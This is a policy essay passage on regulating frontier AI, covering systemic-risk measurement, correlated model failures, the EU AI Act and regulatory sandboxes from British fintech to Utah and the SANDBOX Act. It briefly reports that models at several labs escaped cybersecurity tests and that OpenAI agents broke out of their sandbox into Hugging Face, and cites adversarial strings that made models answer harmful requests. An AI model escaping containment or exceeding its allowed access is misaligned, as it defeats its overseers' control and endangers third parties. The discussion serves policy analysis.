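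The weighting gives the lab a good reason to give outsiders more access. The lab is 412 weighted hours short. An outside contractor with partial access would need about 840 hours to make up the difference, because each of its hours counts as 0.49. A government institute with full access would need 364 more hours, because its earlier 80 hours would also count in full.

The reward for openness is less reliable. Mehta writes that partial disclosure pushes Model X into the strictest tier. But if the lab disclosed everything about the model's tools and the independence score settled at 0.70, the cautious estimate of its reach would still give a score of 5.25 × 10²⁵, which would keep it in that tier. If its reach were settled at 0.15, the score would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, low enough to leave the tier even with independence still at 0.85.

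A more serious problem is that Mehta's proposed Capability Surge Index could miss a rise in risk that every lab shares, which is what a macroprudential measure should catch. Like the credit gap, the index would signal when officials should tighten the rules for everyone. It mainly tracks how fast the leading labs' combined compute-at-risk is growing, but Mehta measures independence and reach relative to the most independent and most widely used models of the day. If two labs score 1 and 0.8 for independence and both double how long their agents can work alone, they may still score 1 and 0.8. The index also includes dangerous-capability thresholds and benchmark results, which would help, but fixed scales would be a better solution.

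Regulators release the buffer in banking when banks take losses, whereas Mehta would relax the controls on AI when progress slows, partly because rules that never loosen are less likely to survive politically. But slower progress doesn't make an existing dangerous model safer, so it would make more sense to relax the requirements for new models than the controls on old ones.

### Do AI labs share the same risks?

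The case for watching the whole industry is strongest if the labs' models tend to fail together, and some evidence suggests they do. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) found strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked up to 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

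These studies support the idea of shared weaknesses, but the result for Claude 2 shows that labs can differ a lot. The studies also cover tricks and wrong answers, which may be weak evidence of whether agents at different labs would escape control in the same way.

The break-ins of 2026 are more relevant and harder to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all found that their models had got out of cybersecurity tests, which suggests a common cause, perhaps in how the companies run such tests. But the reports came close together partly because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so a coordinator who counted reports could conclude that the danger had grown when companies were only searching more.

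Correlation between firms' risks also matters differently in AI than in finance. Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance of causing a particular disaster in a year. If the risks are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one lab causes it and about a three in a billion chance that all five do. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both chances are 2%. In finance, correlated risks are the greater concern, because healthy banks can lend to a failing bank or take it over, but none can do so when they all fail. In AI, one lab's failure may be enough to cause a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, in which case independent risks are worse because they make at least one failure more likely.

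If many hospitals or banks relied on similar models for their defence, the bigger worry would be that those models could all fail at once. Problems can also spread directly between developers, for instance through compromised shared software. Many developers get models from Hugging Face, so a more destructive intruder there might have reached several companies at once. Mehta lists other possible links, including cloud providers, training data and staff who change jobs, but concedes that nobody yet collects the data to measure them. Banking regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure similar links between banks.

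The evidence therefore supports the clearinghouse more than the industry-wide buffer. If labs have even some weaknesses in common, a warning from one is useful to the rest, and officials can pass it on without an index.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, for dangers that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, including harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model can pose systemic risk in this sense even if no other company's model has the same problem. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission can add other models to the category because of their abilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

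Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Signatories promise to file an initial report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. This is more useful than California's harm-based list of incidents. But Mehta points out that the Act largely excludes tools a company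 builds purely for internal use, so it might not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's maximum fine for a single violation.

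The Act also has a small early-warning system. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. Each alert must identify the developer concerned, so the procedure works better for a single dangerous model than for a weakness that several companies' models share.

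## Regulatory sandboxes: from British fintech to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out an AI system under official supervision before they sell it. The idea comes from British finance. In June 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, began taking applications for its sandbox from companies whose products didn't fit its rules.

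### How the British sandbox works

A financial start-up usually needs the FCA's authorisation to serve customers, which is slow and expensive to get. Investors often don't want to pay for that until they know the product works, and the start-up can't show that it works without customers. The sandbox gives the start-up limited permission to test the product with customers for a short time.

1. **Application.** The firm explains what is new about its product, whom it would help and how it would test it. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* also ask whether the firm really needs the sandbox. A firm with a large compliance department, or with a product that fits the existing rules, is a weaker candidate.
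2. **Test plan.** The firm and the FCA agree on what the test is for and how to protect the customers who take part. A case manager helps.
3. **Permission.** The firm gets a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test. The FCA can also give it individual guidance, waive one of the FCA's own rules, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action.
4. **Testing.** According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, this normally lasts about six months. The number of customers is small.
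5. **Exit.** The firm reports its results within three months. If it wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions removed.

Nivaura, a London start-up in the first group, wanted to automate the issuing of bonds. Small companies rarely borrow this way because they have to pay lawyers, registrars and clearing houses. Nivaura's software handled much of the process and recorded the bond on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In late 2017 LuxDeco, an online furniture retailer, used it in the sandbox to issue a bond denominated in the cryptocurrency ether. If the software had failed, it would have harmed only one small borrower and the investors in one bond. In 2019 the London Stock Exchange's parent company led a $20 million investment in Nivaura.

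Many firms found the process harder than they expected. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports a survey in which most participants found authorisation daunting and many struggled to find customers willing to take part in a test. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), which presents the survey, adds that some firms used what they had learned to rethink their business instead of seeking full authorisation.

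### Good for fundraising, but is it good for customers?

The FCA reviewed its own scheme in October 2017. It had accepted 50 of 146 applicants, according to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*, and 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. These figures show that the scheme could run tests and that firms wanted to continue afterwards, but not that the sandbox helped them, because the FCA had picked promising firms and had no comparison group.

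A sandbox that selects promising firms can look far more effective than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats a claim that firms that successfully completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. These firms had to persuade the FCA that their ideas were good and then complete testing successfully, so they would probably have attracted more investment than their peers anyway.

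Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). The FCA admitted firms in groups, so the economists could use the different entry dates to separate the effect of joining from other changes in the market. They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% (from 20% to 30%, for example). Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

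That is decent evidence, though it doesn't completely rule out selection. A firm might apply just when it is ready to grow, and so would have raised more money around that time even without the FCA.

VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that investors find it hard to judge young firms with new products, especially when nobody knows how regulators will treat them. Six months with the FCA may clear up some real doubts, or may just make a firm look approved. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports critics' complaint that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without dealing with systemic risk. Two of the critics, Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, call this "riskwashing". The funding data can't show which explanation is right, because investors would pay more in either case.

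None of these figures measures whether customers lost money, or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw. A firm can survive and attract investors while overcharging its customers. Harm to customers would also be hard to study, since each test involves so few people.

### What Article 57 offers

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants. The EU AI Act treats this as a high-risk use, so the company will have to meet detailed requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, but it isn't sure how they apply to its product. Under Article 57 of the Act, it can apply to join a national sandbox and agree on a plan with the authority that runs it. The plan may include a test with real employers.

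If the authority finds that the software unfairly marks down older applicants, the company has to fix it, and the authority can suspend the test if no fix works. At the end, the company gets a report on what it did and what it learned. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the officials and private bodies that later check the product to take the report "positively into account". But leaving the sandbox doesn't count as approval, and the company still has to show that it complies with the law.

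The company also gets some legal protection. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. The same goes for other laws, such as those on data protection, if the officials responsible for them took part and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage it does to others, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected could still sue. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review think this liability may deter companies from joining. The rule is still sensible, because the applicant never agreed to bear the risks of the experiment.

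The protection from fines won't help companies much at first. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products to August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Companies can't be fined under these rules until they take effect. The advice is more useful because companies can get it before then.

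### One finished sandbox and a later deadline

Member states originally had until August 2, 2026, to open a sandbox, but the same June law gave them another year. In May, when negotiators agreed on the extension, only one of the 27 countries had a sandbox operating.

Spain had started early, admitting 12 high-risk systems to its sandbox in 2025, according to Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Participants received training and advice on their obligations, then adapted their systems and checked them against the Act. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that 44 applications had produced 11 finished systems when the programme closed on June 12. Spain plans new rounds, but unless another country opened a sandbox in the meantime, the EU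 had no national one running under Article 57 in the summer of 2026.

Counts of operational sandboxes vary with the definition. The Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, while a count that August by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which Marcelin cites, included only Spain's. Germany has run a simulation instead of a full sandbox. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre for digital issues, reported in April that two practice cases had helped establish what companies expect and what services a sandbox should provide.

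Many governments lacked the legal basis to go faster. National AI laws name the responsible authorities and give them their powers, but Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found in June that only four of 21 countries surveyed had one in force. The European Commission was also late, adopting common rules for the sandboxes on November 10, more than three months after the original deadline.

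Those rules, set out in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), give small companies priority and normally let them take part for free. Authorities may charge larger companies what the service costs, and must use common criteria to choose participants, partly so that one country's results count in another. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, had warned that national differences could encourage "sandbox arbitrage", where companies look for the most accommodating authority. Common criteria should reduce this, but a small country's authority may still lack the staff to question a company properly.

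On December 4 the EU's governments also agreed on non-binding principles for all regulatory sandboxes, including those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that the principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and call for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal behind the principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

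### Utah's prescription experiment

Utah goes further than the EU by easing rules for particular companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements", which can include smaller fines, time to correct a violation, and compensation for users. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

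The best-known agreement, which lasts 12 months, began in January 2026. It lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the agreement covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Under the plan, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

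Supporters have a good case for trying automated renewals, because patients sometimes stop taking a medicine when renewing it is a nuisance, and that can be more dangerous than an automated renewal. But the office hadn't consulted the board that normally oversees doctors. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to the state's reply the next day, 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

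In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing medical records before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the system with what doctors usually have when they renew one, since they often lack a full record too. This is the right comparison, although it would have been better to make it before the first patient took part.

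Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported that initial results suggested the programme was working. Early results can show whether the software usually agrees with doctors. They are much less informative about rare mistakes. If one renewal in 5,000 caused serious harm, a trial of 1,000 renewals would have an 82% chance of finding no harm at all:

(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

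### Federal waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a national AI sandbox in September 2025. Under his SANDBOX Act, AI companies could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or modified. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that a waiver would last up to two years and that a company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. The company would have to describe the foreseeable risks, tell the public that it was in the sandbox, and report any harm within 72 hours.

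Ten years is long for a test, because by then a product would have an established market and officials would find it hard to restore the old rule. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objected that the White House office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, and that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency responsible for the rule didn't respond within 90 days. An understaffed agency could therefore lose control of its own rules by responding too slowly. Cruz replied that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass", since companies would still have to obey the same laws on matters the waiver didn't cover.

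In February 2026, AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as proposed. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Advice, exemptions and equipment

People use the word "sandbox" for schemes that have little in common. Some only answer companies' legal questions, some suspend rules, and others lend computers or data.

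| Scheme | What a participant gets | Does any rule stop applying? |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Advice and permission for a small live test | Occasionally one of the FCA's own rules |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Advice and a written record of the test | No, but authorities can't fine participants who follow their guidance |
| Utah's agreements | Special terms for one product | Yes, within the limits of the agreement |
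| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waivers lasting up to two years, renewable | Yes, the federal rules in the waiver |
| EU testing facilities | Places and equipment for trying out AI | No |

The EU's testing facilities cover farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million in public money over five years. They help start-ups that can't afford their own test site. But a company can test its product at one without regulators learning how the product behaves, unless they take part.

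For AI, Britain has set up schemes that offer advice or equipment, and has proposed one that would relax rules. In 2024 several regulators opened an AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies a single answer on how the regulators' different rules applied to their products (Cullen International, 2024). In 2025 the FCA added a "Supercharged Sandbox", which offers computing power and software from Nvidia, and a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, whose first participants included the banks NatWest and Monzo. The medicines regulator runs AI Airlock for medical software. In the AI Growth Labs, proposed in October 2025, the government would temporarily relax some rules.

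These schemes are for companies that use AI in a product. In Britain, a separate body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and doesn't offer exemptions in return.

### A frontier model in a sandbox

A financial sandbox depends on keeping the trial small. If 200 customers each put £500 into a new savings product and lose all of it, the total loss is £100,000, which the firm can plan to repay. An AI developer can also begin with a few users, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos, although Anthropic, not a regulator, chose them.

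Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the harm one of them can do with a model that is good at hacking. A developer also can't end the trial once copies of the model are outside its control, so the FCA's last step, in which a failed product leaves the market, has no equivalent in that case.

A small trial is also a poor guide to worldwide use. An error that causes one serious injury in every 5,000 prescription renewals would probably not show up in a trial of 1,000, but it would cause 20,000 serious injuries in 100 million renewals. A state can manage this problem if it can expand a programme slowly and keep checking. The problem is bigger for a general-purpose model, which can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and they will use it for things that nobody tried in the test.

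Some of the danger arises before a model has any customers. "Sandbox" has an older meaning in programming: a sealed-off part of a computer system where software can run without touching anything else. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside that kind of sandbox when they broke into Hugging Face. Limits on who may buy a model wouldn't have helped. Article 57 covers development and training as well as tests with the public, so an EU sandbox could in principle cover this stage, but only if the developer volunteered.

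Nivaura needed special treatment because securities rules were written for the old way of issuing bonds. American law has few such rules for frontier models that a sandbox could relax. California and New York mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and exempting a risky experiment from incident reporting would deprive officials of reports where they need them most. Federal waivers under the SANDBOX Act would help more with rules on subjects such as medical products or lending, which affect companies that build on the models. The waivers also wouldn't suspend the state laws on frontier developers.

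Europe has more rules that a sandbox could relax, but few seem worth relaxing. The Act's duties for developers of the most capable models include testing the models and protecting them from theft, which developers should do with particular care during an experiment. Article 57's sandboxes are also for AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas those duties apply to the underlying models.

The June amendments partly join the two. They let the Commission's AI Office run its own sandbox for certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a large developer could bring its own assistant there. Smaller companies would get priority, however, and the large developer would be a weak candidate by the FCA's standards because it already has ample legal staff. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* lists areas that stay with national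 authorities, including policing, border control and financial institutions.

The European sandbox's protection from fines might transfer well to incident reporting. California's use of OpenAI's own publications against it may make other developers less willing to disclose what goes wrong. A law could exempt developers from fines if they reported near misses promptly and followed officials' instructions for fixing them. As under Article 57, anyone the developer had injured could still sue. The exemption would have to exclude deliberate concealment and repeated failures, or companies would use reports to avoid fines for them. This arrangement need not be called a sandbox, and it would work best where reporting is compulsory.

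### What regulators can learn

The strongest argument for sandboxes is that officials learn from them. An authority that has spent six months with a hiring system knows where the rules are unclear and which tests companies can carry out. Spain turned what it learned into technical guides that any company can use, and these guides probably matter more than the 11 systems that finished. National authorities must also report each year on incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary.

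Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. The full report on a product becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so other companies may never hear about the most instructive failures. Frequent learning can also unsettle the rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act can be seen as a space for perpetual experimentation, and that this makes it a less stable environment.

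Officials can learn more about frontier developers by following each company all year, as bank examiners do, than by waiting for it to apply to a sandbox with a product. Sandboxes make more sense for the thousands of companies that build on frontier models. Their products have identifiable users, often replace a human service that testers can compare them with, and usually conflict with a rule that predates AI. Utah's experiment has all these features, whatever one thinks of how the state began it.

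Even there, the two levels are hard to separate. If a company builds its product on another developer's model and the developer replaces that model a month after the test ends, the product may behave differently even though the company hasn't changed anything. An exit report should therefore name the exact model version officials saw, and the company should have to repeat the important tests when it switches to a new one.
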